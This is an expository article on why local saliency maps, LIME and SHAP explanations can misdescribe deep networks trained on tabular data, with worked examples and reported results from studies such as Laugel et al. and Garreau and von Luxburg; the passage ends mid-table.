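# Unreliability of local saliency maps and surrogate explanations for deep networks on structured data

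## Local explanations of deep networks, and how tables differ from images

A deep network is a function with a very large number of weights, which training adjusts to fit a collection of examples. Nobody can tell from the weights why the trained network gave one loan applicant a score of 0.3 and another 0.7. Over the past fifteen years or so, researchers have developed methods that try to explain such outputs after the fact. Each method takes a trained model and one input, and assigns each part of the input a number that is supposed to measure how much that part contributed to the output.

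Much of this work was developed on photographs, but banks, hospitals and courts keep many of their records as *structured data*, meaning data in named columns. This can be a single table, a database of linked tables, or a multivariate time series (several quantities recorded at the same successive times).

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's behaviour computed after training, without changing the model. It is *local* if it concerns one prediction rather than the whole model, and it is a *feature attribution* if it consists of one number per input column, or "feature". The aim of any such explanation is *faithfulness*, the degree to which it matches what the model does. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, asked for faithfulness near the case being explained. They noted that an explanation can be faithful there without being faithful to the whole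 model, because a column that matters across the data set may not matter for one person.

Faithfulness also differs from plausibility. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* that an explanation can look sensible to a loan officer and still misdescribe the model. The usual test of faithfulness is to alter the columns with high attributions and check whether the output changes accordingly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, objected to tests of this sort because an odd result may be due to the alteration, the model or the attribution. They could not think of an experiment that would distinguish these causes, so they turned to axioms instead.

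### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Write $f$ for the model, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_M)$ for the row to explain, and $f(x)$ for the output, say the probability that a borrower defaults. The simplest attribution is the gradient,

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_M}\right),$$

whose entries state how fast the output changes when one column moves a little and the others stay put. It costs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass. A *saliency map* is an attribution from this gradient or from a close relative of it, such as the gradient times the input value. The word "map" is a leftover from images, where one can paint the numbers over the pixels.

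Gradients fail as explanations where a network's output is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input and one rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so it attributes none of the output to the model's only input.

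Their remedy, *Integrated Gradients*, adds up the gradients on the way to $x$ instead of taking the gradient at $x$ alone. It needs a *baseline* $x'$, a reference input against which to measure the attribution:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In practice, one picks a baseline, places evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the input, and computes the gradient at each point. Each column's attribution is its average gradient multiplied by its change from baseline to input. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 points bring the sum within 5% of the integral. In the flat example, with baseline 0, half of the path has slope 1 and half has slope 0, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which is the entire change in the output. The attributions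 always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the method is in some sense the right one. They claimed that, among attributions that integrate gradients along a fixed path, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims, and give four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of attributions. These results don't determine which baseline to use, so the user still has to choose one.

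### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. It does without gradients and needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a random forest as well as on a network. The idea is to fit a *local surrogate*, a simple and usually linear model $g$, to the outputs of the complex model near $x$. For columns that enter the surrogate as they stand, LIME minimises

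$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. In the original paper, $\Omega$ limits the number of non-zero coefficients to at most $K$. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Generate some thousands of altered copies $z$ of the row.
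2. Run the model on each copy and store the output.
3. Give each copy the weight $\pi_x(z)$, which falls off with its distance from $x$.
4. Select $K$ columns with the lasso, a regression that forces most coefficients to zero, and fit a linear model to the weighted copies by least squares. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Some copies are close to the case and others are far from it, so the explanation depends heavily on the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues made the copies by deleting words from text and greying out patches of images. Tables have no parts that are as obvious to delete, so noise is usually added instead. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) reproduces LIME's copies by adding a random draw from a standard normal distribution to every column.

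Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled copies and showing the user that figure along with the coefficients.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the columns as the members and the prediction as the winnings, and gave the resulting family of methods the name SHAP. Let $N$ be the set of all $M$ columns, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the columns in the set $S$ are known. The share of column $i$ is

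$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The Shapley value of column $i$ is the average change in the model's output when that column's value is revealed. The columns are revealed one at a time, and the average is taken over all possible orders.

The Shapley value is hard to compute for two reasons. First, most models cannot accept a row with missing values, so whoever computes it must choose a definition of $v(S)$. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, usually fills the unknown columns with values from a set of background rows and averages the outputs. Second, the number of sets doubles with every column, so a table with 20 columns has 1,048,576 sets.

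KernelSHAP gets round the count by regression. It draws a sample of on-off patterns $z$, one switch per column. Columns that are on keep the value they have in the row under explanation, columns that are off take background values, and the model supplies an output for each mixed row. KernelSHAP then fits the linear model $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ to these outputs with the weights

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M - |z|)},$$

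where $|z|$ is the number of columns that are on. With four columns, a pattern with one or three columns on has weight 1/4 and a pattern with two on has weight 1/8, so the fit leans towards the nearly empty and nearly full patterns. For the patterns with everything off or everything on the weight is infinite. The software handles those as exact conditions: $\phi_0$ must equal the average output over the background, and all the terms together must add up to $f(x)$. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fit over all patterns gives the Shapley values exactly. A sample of patterns gives an estimate.

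LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a weighted linear model to the network's outputs for altered versions of a row. LIME weights each altered row by its distance from the original, whereas KernelSHAP weights it only by how many columns kept their original values.

Lundberg and Lee also gave a uniqueness theorem. Shapley values are the only attributions that add up to the output, give an absent column zero, and never lower a column's share when its contribution rises in every context. The theorem holds for a given $v$, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the choice of $v$ is often the most consequential decision.

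Some explanations do not attribute the model's decision to individual columns. A *counterfactual explanation* is a nearby input that the model classifies differently, for example the same applicant with a smaller loan. It shows a change that would have altered the decision.

### One prediction worked by hand

Take a network that consists of a single ReLU,

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2).$$

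The input $x_1$ could be monthly income and $x_2$ monthly debt payments, both in thousands, and the output could be a credit limit that cannot fall below zero. The applicant has income 3 and payments 1, so the limit is 2. At the baseline (0, 0), the limit is 0.

At (3, 1) the difference $x_1 - x_2$ is positive and the function is simply $x_1 - x_2$. The gradient is (1, −1).

Integrated Gradients follows the points $(3\alpha, \alpha)$ from the baseline to the applicant. Income exceeds payments at every point on this path after the baseline, so the gradient at those points is (1, −1). Multiplying by the distances travelled, 3 and 1, gives (3, −1), which add up to 2 as they should. The function has a corner at the baseline and therefore no derivative there, but one point does not affect an integral. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show more generally that networks with ReLU and max functions get the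 same Integrated Gradients as smoothed approximations to them.

For the Shapley values one needs the output for every set of known columns, with zeros for the unknown ones:

- nothing known: $f(0,0) = 0$
- income only: $f(3,0) = 3$
- payments only: $f(0,1) = \max(0,-1) = 0$
- both: $f(3,1) = 2$

If income comes first, it adds 3 and payments then subtract 1. If payments come first, they change nothing, because the limit is already at its floor, and income then adds 2. The averages are $(3 + 2)/2 = 2.5$ for income and $(-1 + 0)/2 = -0.5$ for payments. KernelSHAP gives the same values. With two columns, each pattern with one column on has weight 1/2, and minimising $\tfrac12(3 - \phi_1)^2 + \tfrac12(0 - \phi_2)^2$ subject to $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 2$ gives (2.5, −0.5).

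One applicant's debt payments therefore get −1 from two methods and −0.5 from a third, although the model is transparent and nobody has made a mistake. The gradient measures the effect of a small change from the applicant's current position, where another 100 of payments would lower credit by 100. Integrated Gradients compares the applicant with somebody who has neither income nor debts, and increases the two columns together in fixed proportion. The floor never takes effect along that path. Shapley values use the same comparison but switch the columns on one at a time in random order. In half of the orders, debt is switched on before income, and the floor stops it from lowering the credit.

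LIME's coefficients depend on the width of its neighbourhood. If the copies come from a normal distribution around (3, 1) with standard deviation 1 in each column, about 92% of them have income above payments. If they are also weighted equally, the fitted coefficients approach (0.92, −0.92) as the number of samples grows. A narrower neighbourhood brings the coefficients closer to the gradient. If the bank refuses everyone with a limit of zero, the nearest counterfactual is at (2, 2).

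The gap can be wider than this. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), where Integrated Gradients gives the whole output to $x_1$ and Shapley values split it evenly. They thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other, which seems fair. In practice, a user who receives one of these vectors is rarely told which question it is meant to answer.

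### What changes outside images

People can roughly check a saliency map over a photograph by looking at it. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the image patches LIME picked out for Google's Inception network looked quite natural to people. Other researchers have drawn boxes around the objects in photographs and computed how much of the attribution falls inside. These checks are not very strong, because an object's surroundings can legitimately contribute to its label, as Sundararajan and colleagues remark about the leaf under a butterfly. Such checks are hardly possible for a row in a table. Pereira and colleagues set aside all tests of whether an attribution lies in the right region, because a row has no regions.

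Readers can sometimes spot a problem from an explanation of tabular data. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical data set in which the patient's identification number strongly predicted the diagnosis. Anyone who saw that column at the top of an explanation would know something was wrong with the data. But most columns in a loan file might reasonably matter, in either direction, so a reader with no independent idea whether "years at current address" should have an attribution of +0.04 or −0.04 will accept either.

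A single column can matter far more than a single pixel. If the column is sex or race, a court or regulator may have to decide whether the model relied on it. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, list the European Union's AI Act, its data protection regulation and the revised Basel rules for banks among the frameworks that require lenders to show that their models are explainable and free of discrimination. Slack and colleagues name detecting such bias as one of the main uses of post-hoc explanations. Researchers often use two data sets with columns of this kind, COMPAS and German Credit. COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica collected, covers the criminal history, jail and prison time, demographic details and risk scores of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51.4% of them African-American. German Credit describes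 1,000 loan applicants, 69% of them men, in 20 columns on their accounts, credit history, employment and personal circumstances, and labels each applicant as a good or bad customer.

Pixels all hold the same kind of value on the same scale, whereas the columns of a table mix amounts, counts, dates and categories, and their units are arbitrary. Entering income in thousands of euros instead of euros multiplies the gradient for income by 1,000 while the model's decisions stay the same. Integrated Gradients avoids this particular problem because the distance $x_i - x'_i$ shrinks by the same factor.

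Categorical columns cause a different problem, because many networks accept only numbers. The usual solution is *one-hot encoding*, which turns a column with the values "owns", "rents" and "lives free" into three columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. A gradient with respect to one of these columns describes the effect of changing the 1 or 0 slightly, which cannot happen to a real applicant. The path used by Integrated Gradients passes through similarly impossible inputs, such as 0.5 for "owns" and 0.5 for "rents". If KernelSHAP switches the three columns separately, it can produce an applicant who both owns and rents, or one with no housing status at all. The attribution for housing is also split into three numbers, which the user must add up or compare one by one.

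These are examples of *off-distribution inputs*, which are unlike any the model would meet in use. Many more arise because columns depend on one another. Age limits how long a person can have held a job, and a past bankruptcy affects the credit score. A method that changes columns independently will eventually create a 22-year-old with 25 years of service, and the model's output for that row enters the explanation like any other, even though training did not constrain it. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated in 2017 that the mixed rows behind Shapley values could cause such artefacts. Lundberg and Lee's definition avoids the problem by making $v(S)$ the expected output given the known values, so that the unknown columns take only values compatible with them, but they then assumed that the columns are independent to make the computation feasible.

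Sarpong and Commey call the version that fills in values regardless of the known ones *marginal* and the version that takes them into account *conditional*, and note that the two agree only when the columns are independent. Suppose the model is $f = x_1$, and a second column $x_2$, which the model ignores, is an exact copy of $x_1$. For the row (1, 1), with an average output of 0, the marginal Shapley values are (1, 0). The conditional ones are (0.5, 0.5), because knowing $x_2$ is as good as knowing $x_1$. If $x_2$ is the applicant's sex, the conditional version attributes half the output to a column the model never reads, while the marginal version attributes nothing to sex even though the model uses a perfect stand-in for it. Which version is preferable depends on whether the law at issue prohibits using the column or using the information in it. The conditional version is also harder to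 use in practice, because somebody must estimate how the columns depend on one another, and errors in that estimate carry over into the attributions.

Finally, tables have no natural baseline. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues propose a black image, which contains nothing and gets a score near zero. In loan data, a row of zeros would describe an applicant aged 0. Sarpong and Commey list the average of the data and random draws from the training set among the common alternatives, but the average applicant in German Credit is 69% male, and random draws give an average over many different comparisons. The choice of baseline can change the sign of an attribution. In the example above, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 2), a person with no income and debt payments of 2, makes Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on (1.5, 0.5). The applicant's debt payments of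 1 counted against the credit limit in the comparison with somebody who had no debt, but count in its favour in the comparison with somebody who owes more. Both results are correct for the same model and person, so a report that gives only "debt payments: +0.5" omits the baseline readers need to interpret it.

### Why deep networks now run on tables

For a long time, deep networks did well on time series and text but predicted less accurately than other models on ordinary tables, so there was little reason to explain them there. The standard choice for tables was gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Common implementations are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

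That has changed within about two years. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 data sets chosen from 1,053 candidates, deep networks such as TabM and RealMLP performed about as well as boosted trees or better. *Tabular foundation models* did too on small data. The best known of these is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and is pretrained on artificial tables that a random generator produces from invented causal relationships. It needs no further training to be used on a real problem. The network takes in the labelled rows and the new row together and predicts the outcome for the new row in one pass.

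The current version is TabPFN-3, released in May 2026. Its developer, Prior Labs, says in the technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026) that it beats tuned and ensembled boosted trees in at least 80% of comparisons on TabArena and handles tables of up to a million rows. Companies tend to choose flattering comparisons, so independent tests matter more here. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 data sets of loan defaults, including German Credit. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter, where 0.5 is chance. TabPFN-3 averaged 0.764 and CatBoost, the best conventional method, averaged 0.750. The margin is small but fairly consistent, with TabPFN-3 coming first on 25 of the 70 test splits (five per data set) and CatBoost on 4. The margin shrinks with more data, from 0.700 against 0.677 at 750 rows to 0.763 against 0.754 at 30,000.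 TabPFN-3 also underestimated the average default rate on all 14 data sets, which is a problem for a bank.

Other results are mixed. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN outperforms XGBoost on average across 49 classification data sets (0.854 against 0.828). In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 leads XGBoost on the small medical tables Diabetes and Heart, but XGBoost is clearly ahead on two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.819 against 0.792) and eICU (0.792 against 0.759). A deep network is therefore now a reasonable first choice on small and medium-sized tables, though boosted trees still win on some important data. However, Baesens and colleagues observe that the closest thing to an industry standard in credit is still the linear model, which needs no post-hoc explanation.

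Where deep networks are used on tabular data, explanation methods are used too. Baesens and colleagues describe SHAP as already popular in the credit industry. Prior Labs has connected TabPFN to a library that estimates Shapley values, and reports that explaining one row takes about one second with a training table of 200,000 rows and 500 columns. These values attribute the prediction only to the columns of the new row, and hold fixed the labelled rows that the network also takes as input, although the prediction depends on those as well.

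The type of model also determines which methods apply. LIME and KernelSHAP need only a model's outputs, so a weakness in how they sample or fit that appears on a random forest also applies to a network, though perhaps not to the same degree. Saliency maps and Integrated Gradients need a usable gradient. A decision tree has none because its output is constant between thresholds and jumps at them, so evidence about gradient methods has to come from networks or other smooth models.

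## A local linear surrogate that follows the global boundary

LIME's coefficients are meant to describe a model's behavior near one row. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) showed in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that, on tabular data, the coefficients can instead describe the model's overall shape. The problem starts with the samples LIME uses, before it fits the surrogate.

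### Where the samples come from

By default, the LIME library's version for tables draws new rows from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the whole data set, rather than altering copies of the row it is explaining. Explanations for two very different rows therefore use samples from the same distribution. LIME uses the row being explained only afterwards, to weight the samples by their closeness to it.

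These weights favor nearby samples less than one might expect. The library's weight is $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance to the row and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, by default $0.75\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ columns. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, object that this width exceeds 1 as soon as there are two columns and so cannot count as local. A simple calculation supports their objection. If every column has standard deviation 1, a sample that differs from the applicant by one standard deviation in every column has $D^2 = d$. Its weight is then $\exp(-1/1.125) \approx 0.41$ for any number of columns, compared with 1 for an exact copy of the applicant.

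Laugel and colleagues distinguish columns with a global influence, which affect predictions across the whole table, from columns with a local influence, which matter only in some small region. In a decision tree, the columns near the root have a global influence and those just above the leaves have a local one. They claim that a surrogate fitted to samples from everywhere will favour the global columns and hide the local ones.

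Some versions of LIME sample around the row being explained instead of across the whole table. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, describe LIME as sampling from a normal distribution centred on the row. Pereira and colleagues used another implementation, Captum, with 200 samples from a Gaussian neighbourhood of the row and a kernel width of 0.1. The objection applies in full only to the version that samples the whole table, so readers of a LIME explanation need to know which version produced it.

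### The half-moons experiment

Laugel and colleagues tested their claim on "half-moons", a two-dimensional data set of 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents, one per class. They trained a random forest with default settings on part of the data, and it reached an AUC of 0.93 on the rest. The forest's decision boundary is a curve in the plane, and LIME's is the straight line where the surrogate's output equals 0.5.

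LIME produced lines with similar slopes for three points in different parts of the plot, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point. Near one of them, the boundary sloped down while LIME's line sloped up. For another point, picked at random, LIME's line was almost horizontal, as a single line through the whole data set would be, but the nearby boundary was closer to vertical. A reader of the coefficients would have concluded that the vertical coordinate decided the class, when a small horizontal move could change it.

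To measure the mismatch they defined *Local Fidelity*. For a model $b$, a row $x$ and its surrogate $s_x$,

$$\mathrm{LocalFid}(x, s_x) = \mathrm{Acc}_{x_i \in V_x}\bigl(b(x_i),\, s_x(x_i)\bigr).$$

$V_x$ is a ball around $x$ with radius $r_{\mathrm{fid}}$, expressed as a fraction of the distance from $x$ to the farthest row in the data. One samples new points uniformly from the ball and measures how well the surrogate reproduces the model's classes on them. Acc can be any accuracy measure; the paper uses AUC. The surrogate is fitted without using the ball, so one can vary the radius to see at what scale the explanation holds.

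For all three points, LIME's fidelity was lower in small balls than in large ones, the opposite of what a local method should achieve. A large ball contains most of both crescents, and a roughly horizontal line separates most of that region correctly. A small ball contains only the nearby piece of the boundary, which runs in another direction, so the same line puts many points on the wrong side. Across the test set, fidelity was low where the local boundary departed from the general trend. LIME did well elsewhere, but a global model would have done equally well in those areas.

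### Fitting at the nearest boundary

The remedy that Laugel and colleagues propose, Local Surrogate (LS), moves the samples to the piece of boundary closest to the row:

1. Generate points in a sphere around $x$ and let the sphere grow until it contains a point that the model puts in the other class. Call that point $x_{\mathrm{border}}$.
2. Draw new points evenly from a ball around $x_{\mathrm{border}}$, not around $x$. The experiments used a radius of 0.3.
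3. Ask the model for the class of each point.
4. Fit a linear model to these classes, and read off its coefficients.

A ball around $x$ might contain one class only, in which case there is no boundary to learn. A ball around $x_{\mathrm{border}}$ contains both.

They compared LS with default LIME and with LIME-K, which is LIME with a narrower kernel tuned to each data set. Besides half-moons they used the numerical columns of four public data sets on breast cancer, credit card defaults, the popularity of online news and tennis matches. For each of these they trained a random forest of 200 trees and averaged Local Fidelity over the test rows, with the standard deviation in brackets:

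| Method | Half-moons | Breast cancer | Credit | News | Tennis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.89 (0.07) | 0.86 (0.07) | 0.67 (0.21) | 0.64 (0.10) | 0.85 (0.12) |
| LIME-K | 0.96 (0.06) | 0.87 (0.07) | 0.70 (0.18) | 0.67 (0.10) | 0.83 (0.13) |
| LS | 0.97 (0.03) | 0.96 (0.02) | 0.85 (0.12) | 0.79 (0.07) | 0.98 (0.02) |

The paper gives two evaluation radii for half-moons, 0.2 in the text and 0.05 in the table's caption. The text and caption both give 0.05 for the four real data sets, so the inconsistency affects only the half-moons figures.

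On half-moons the narrower kernel closes nearly the whole gap, but on the real data it gains at most 0.03, and on tennis it loses 0.02. This is probably because many samples fall close to any point when there are only two columns, whereas in a wider table almost all samples drawn from everywhere are far away, and reweighting cannot add nearby ones. The credit figures are the most worrying for practice, because an average of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.21 means that LIME's surrogate ranked nearby points little better than chance for many cardholders.

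The comparison favours LS somewhat, because LS learns classes near the boundary and the score measures how well a surrogate reproduces classes, whereas LIME fits the model's probabilities. AUC also requires both classes inside the ball, and Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a radius too small to reach the boundary causes trouble. The two methods also serve different purposes. For an applicant whom the model rejects by a wide margin, LS describes a distant boundary, not how the model's score behaves near the applicant. Poyiadzi and colleagues add that there is no rule for choosing the ball's size, and that a single boundary point may not be enough when the boundary passes the row on several sides.

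### The theory of bins and kernel widths

The experiment shows that LIME's line can point the wrong way. Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg worked out what LIME's coefficients converge to as the number of samples grows. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), their first paper on the subject, analyzes a slightly simplified LIME applied to a linear model, where the right answer is known.

By default, LIME for tables also cuts each column into four bins at the quartiles. The surrogate then receives only a 1 or 0 per column, with 1 meaning that the sample falls in the same bin as the row being explained. Each coefficient therefore applies to a condition such as "income is between 1.5 and 7.8", and it compares the model's output for samples inside that bin with its output for samples outside.

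Garreau and von Luxburg found that when the model being explained is linear, each surrogate coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that column, so a column the model ignores gets zero. But the factor of proportionality differs between columns, depends on the kernel width, and can be zero. In their example, the model is $f = 10x_1 - 10x_2$ and the data has eight further columns that it ignores. At a kernel width of 1, the coefficients for $x_1$ and $x_2$ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient for $x_2$ was zero and the one for $x_1$ was not, so the explanation omitted one of the two columns the model uses.

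The vanishing has a simple cause. Suppose the samples in column $j$ have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the row has the value $x_j$. After weighting, the samples centre on

$$\frac{\sigma^2 m + s^2 x_j}{\sigma^2 + s^2},$$

which slides from the row's own value towards the mean of the data as the kernel widens. If it lands on the midpoint of the bin, samples inside the bin and samples outside have the same average value in that column. A linear model's output is then the same on average too, and the coefficient is zero. With $m = 0$, $s = 1$ and $x_j = 0.5$, the bin runs from 0 to 0.674, and the coefficient disappears at a width of about 0.70. Slightly narrower and slightly wider kernels give it opposite signs.

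In a longer paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), the same two researchers analysed the default implementation, which measures distance by counting the columns in which the bins differ. For a linear model, the kernel width has no effect on the coefficients, but the number of bins does. Take a column spread evenly from −10 to 10 and a row just above the middle. With four bins, the row's bin averages 2.5 and the others average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the model's slope. With five bins, both averages are 0, so the coefficient is 0 however steep the slope. The researchers confirmed this on a model with ten columns, where every coefficient fell close to zero when they went from four bins to five.

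Two more of their results matter for Laugel's complaint. All rows that share the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model treats them differently. And with a very wide kernel and four bins, the coefficient of column $j$ is

$$\tfrac{4}{3}\bigl(\text{average output in the row's bin of column } j \;-\; \text{average output overall}\bigr),$$

where both averages run over samples from the entire table. Nothing in this expression is local except the choice of bin.

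An invented example shows how a surrogate that follows the global boundary can hide the reason for a decision. A lender's model uses income, age and savings. It approves everyone whose income is in the top half, except that applicants in the youngest quarter whose income is in the third quarter (just above the median) also need savings in the top half. The model rejects such an applicant if their savings are in the lowest quarter, and more savings would reverse the decision. At the default width, LIME's coefficients for this applicant approach +0.50 for income, −0.17 for age and −0.06 for savings. The savings coefficient is small because savings matter in only one sixteenth of the sampled rows, while income matters everywhere. An applicant who read this explanation would conclude that income counted strongly in their favour and savings hardly counted.

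When the kernel is narrowed to a width of about 0.46, the coefficient for income is zero. At smaller widths it is negative, because most other income levels would have led to refusal anyway but the highest would have led to approval. Garreau and von Luxburg observed similar sign changes when explaining a smooth kernel model trained on a real data set of wine measurements. They called this "a worrying phenomenon", since a user who trusts the sign would draw opposite conclusions at different widths.

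Their practical advice, however, is to use a wide kernel, which avoids the range where the coefficients vanish or change sign, and they consider the default satisfactory. Laugel and colleagues want the opposite. A wide kernel gives stable coefficients, but these describe the model over the whole table. Local behavior, which the explanation should describe, requires a narrow kernel, but with one LIME in its current form often returns nothing usable.

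### Whether there is a right degree of locality

Renard and Laugel later relaxed their position. In *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021), written with Poyiadzi and colleagues, they argued against looking for a single right level of locality. They trained a neural network on half-moons and fitted linear surrogates to 2,000 points from balls of shrinking radius around one point. The first column's coefficient was positive in the largest ball but negative in the smaller ones, where the surrogate matched the network better. Little changed between the two smallest balls, and they say the choice between those is up to the user. A surrogate for a tiny region is accurate but covers hardly any other cases, so they recommend fitting surrogates over a range of radii and looking at all of them.

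The useful radius depends on who wants the explanation. In the companion paper on explanation objectives, a customer refused credit wants to know how their case differs from similar customers who were accepted, while a regulator examining the same model looks for discrimination. These are different mathematical problems, and the goal of "explaining the prediction" doesn't specify which one a method solves.

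This is a good reply to anyone who thinks LS has found the correct neighbourhood, but it is a weaker defence of default LIME. A user who chooses a wide neighbourhood knows what the explanation refers to, but default LIME sets the width from the number of columns alone, and the usual bar chart of coefficients does not show that width.

### Sampling at the chosen scale

LIME needs a different sampling method if the user wants a narrow kernel. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, studied why narrow kernels fail. They used LIME with binning switched off to explain a random forest trained on wine data. At a kernel width of 0.1, all of LIME's coefficients were zero, because nearly all the weight fell on the row being explained and a constant fits a single point perfectly. Widening the kernel from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the columns.

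Smoothed LIME (s-LIME) changes how samples are drawn instead of weighting them by distance. For a table, it draws them from a normal distribution centred on the row with standard deviation $\sigma$, and counts them all equally. A smaller $\sigma$ brings the samples closer to the row instead of discarding most of them. If the model has a gradient at the row, the coefficients approach that gradient as $\sigma$ shrinks, so they have a definite meaning when $\sigma$ is small. As in LIME, the sampling doesn't account for how columns depend on one another, but small steps from a real row produce fewer unrealistic rows than draws from the whole table.

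Other repairs also change the surrogate. Shrestha and colleagues sample in a ball around the row and fit a surrogate made of several straight pieces, which can better approximate a model that is curved even within the neighbourhood. *SymTorch* (2026) replaces the line with a symbolic formula, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces it with a small tree trained like a network. Both report a closer fit than LIME's on most of their tables, but users have more to read than one number per column. *Green LIME* (2025) describes the choice of a reasonable kernel width as still under discussion.

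### From random forests to neural networks

The 2018 experiments used random forests, so it is unclear how much of this applies to deep networks. Laugel and colleagues thought the choice of classifier did not matter, because the methods they compared work with any model. A surrogate can make the same error on a network whose local boundary differs from its global one, but only tests on networks can show how large the error is.

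Shrestha and colleagues ran such tests on a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. They measured the typical gap (root mean squared error) between the network's probabilities and the surrogate's near each row. On a wine data set, LIME at its default width had a gap of 0.499, while always predicting 0.5 would give a gap of at most 0.5. LEMON, an earlier method that also fits a straight line but samples from a ball around the row, reduced the gap to 0.273, and the bending surrogate reduced it to 0.202. For a random forest on the same data, the gaps were 0.376, 0.124 and 0.065. The test points came from the same kind of ball that LEMON and the new method train on, which favours those two methods, but LIME's error on the network is too large for this to explain.

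Gaudel and colleagues compared networks and forests directly, using $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. Each method got its best width:

| Data set and model | LIME | s-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, neural network | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.30 | 0.30 |

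On COMPAS, LIME fits both forests and networks poorly, but s-LIME's fix works much better on the network. A sufficiently small neighbourhood contains none of the steps in a forest's output, so s-LIME returns zeros, which are correct but useless. A network with smooth activations has a slope that a linear surrogate can match in a small enough neighbourhood. The high $R^2$ values for networks should still be treated with some caution, because any smooth function is nearly linear at that scale and each method's $R^2$ refers to its own neighbourhood.

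Gaudel and colleagues also ran a more convincing check, in which the correct answers are known. They explained a logistic regression on COMPAS, where one can read off which columns the model uses. s-LIME recovered all of these columns, while LIME recovered 52% of them on average.

The networks in these tabular tests are small, and none of these studies tested a pretrained transformer such as TabPFN. The largest network that Gaudel and colleagues explained on structured data was a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, which classified time series of starlight. For this network, s-LIME raised the average $R^2$ from 0.44 to 0.87, but the best widths for three individual series were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. For a logistic regression on the same data, one width suited every series. A fixed default width is therefore hard to justify for a deep network, and Gaudel and colleagues suggest choosing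 the width that gives the surrogate the highest $R^2$. On the models whose important inputs they knew, the width with the best fit also identified those inputs best.

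## Gradient saliency when columns depend on one another

As the neighbourhood in s-LIME shrinks, its coefficients approach the model's gradient at the row being explained. This gradient can be computed without a neighbourhood or samples. But when columns in a table depend on one another, models that give the same output for every real row can have very different gradients.

### Two columns that are always equal

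Suppose a table has two columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with the same value in every row, perhaps because two departments both recorded the applicant's salary. Three models of this table are:

| Model | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (4, 4) | Gradient | Projected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 4 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
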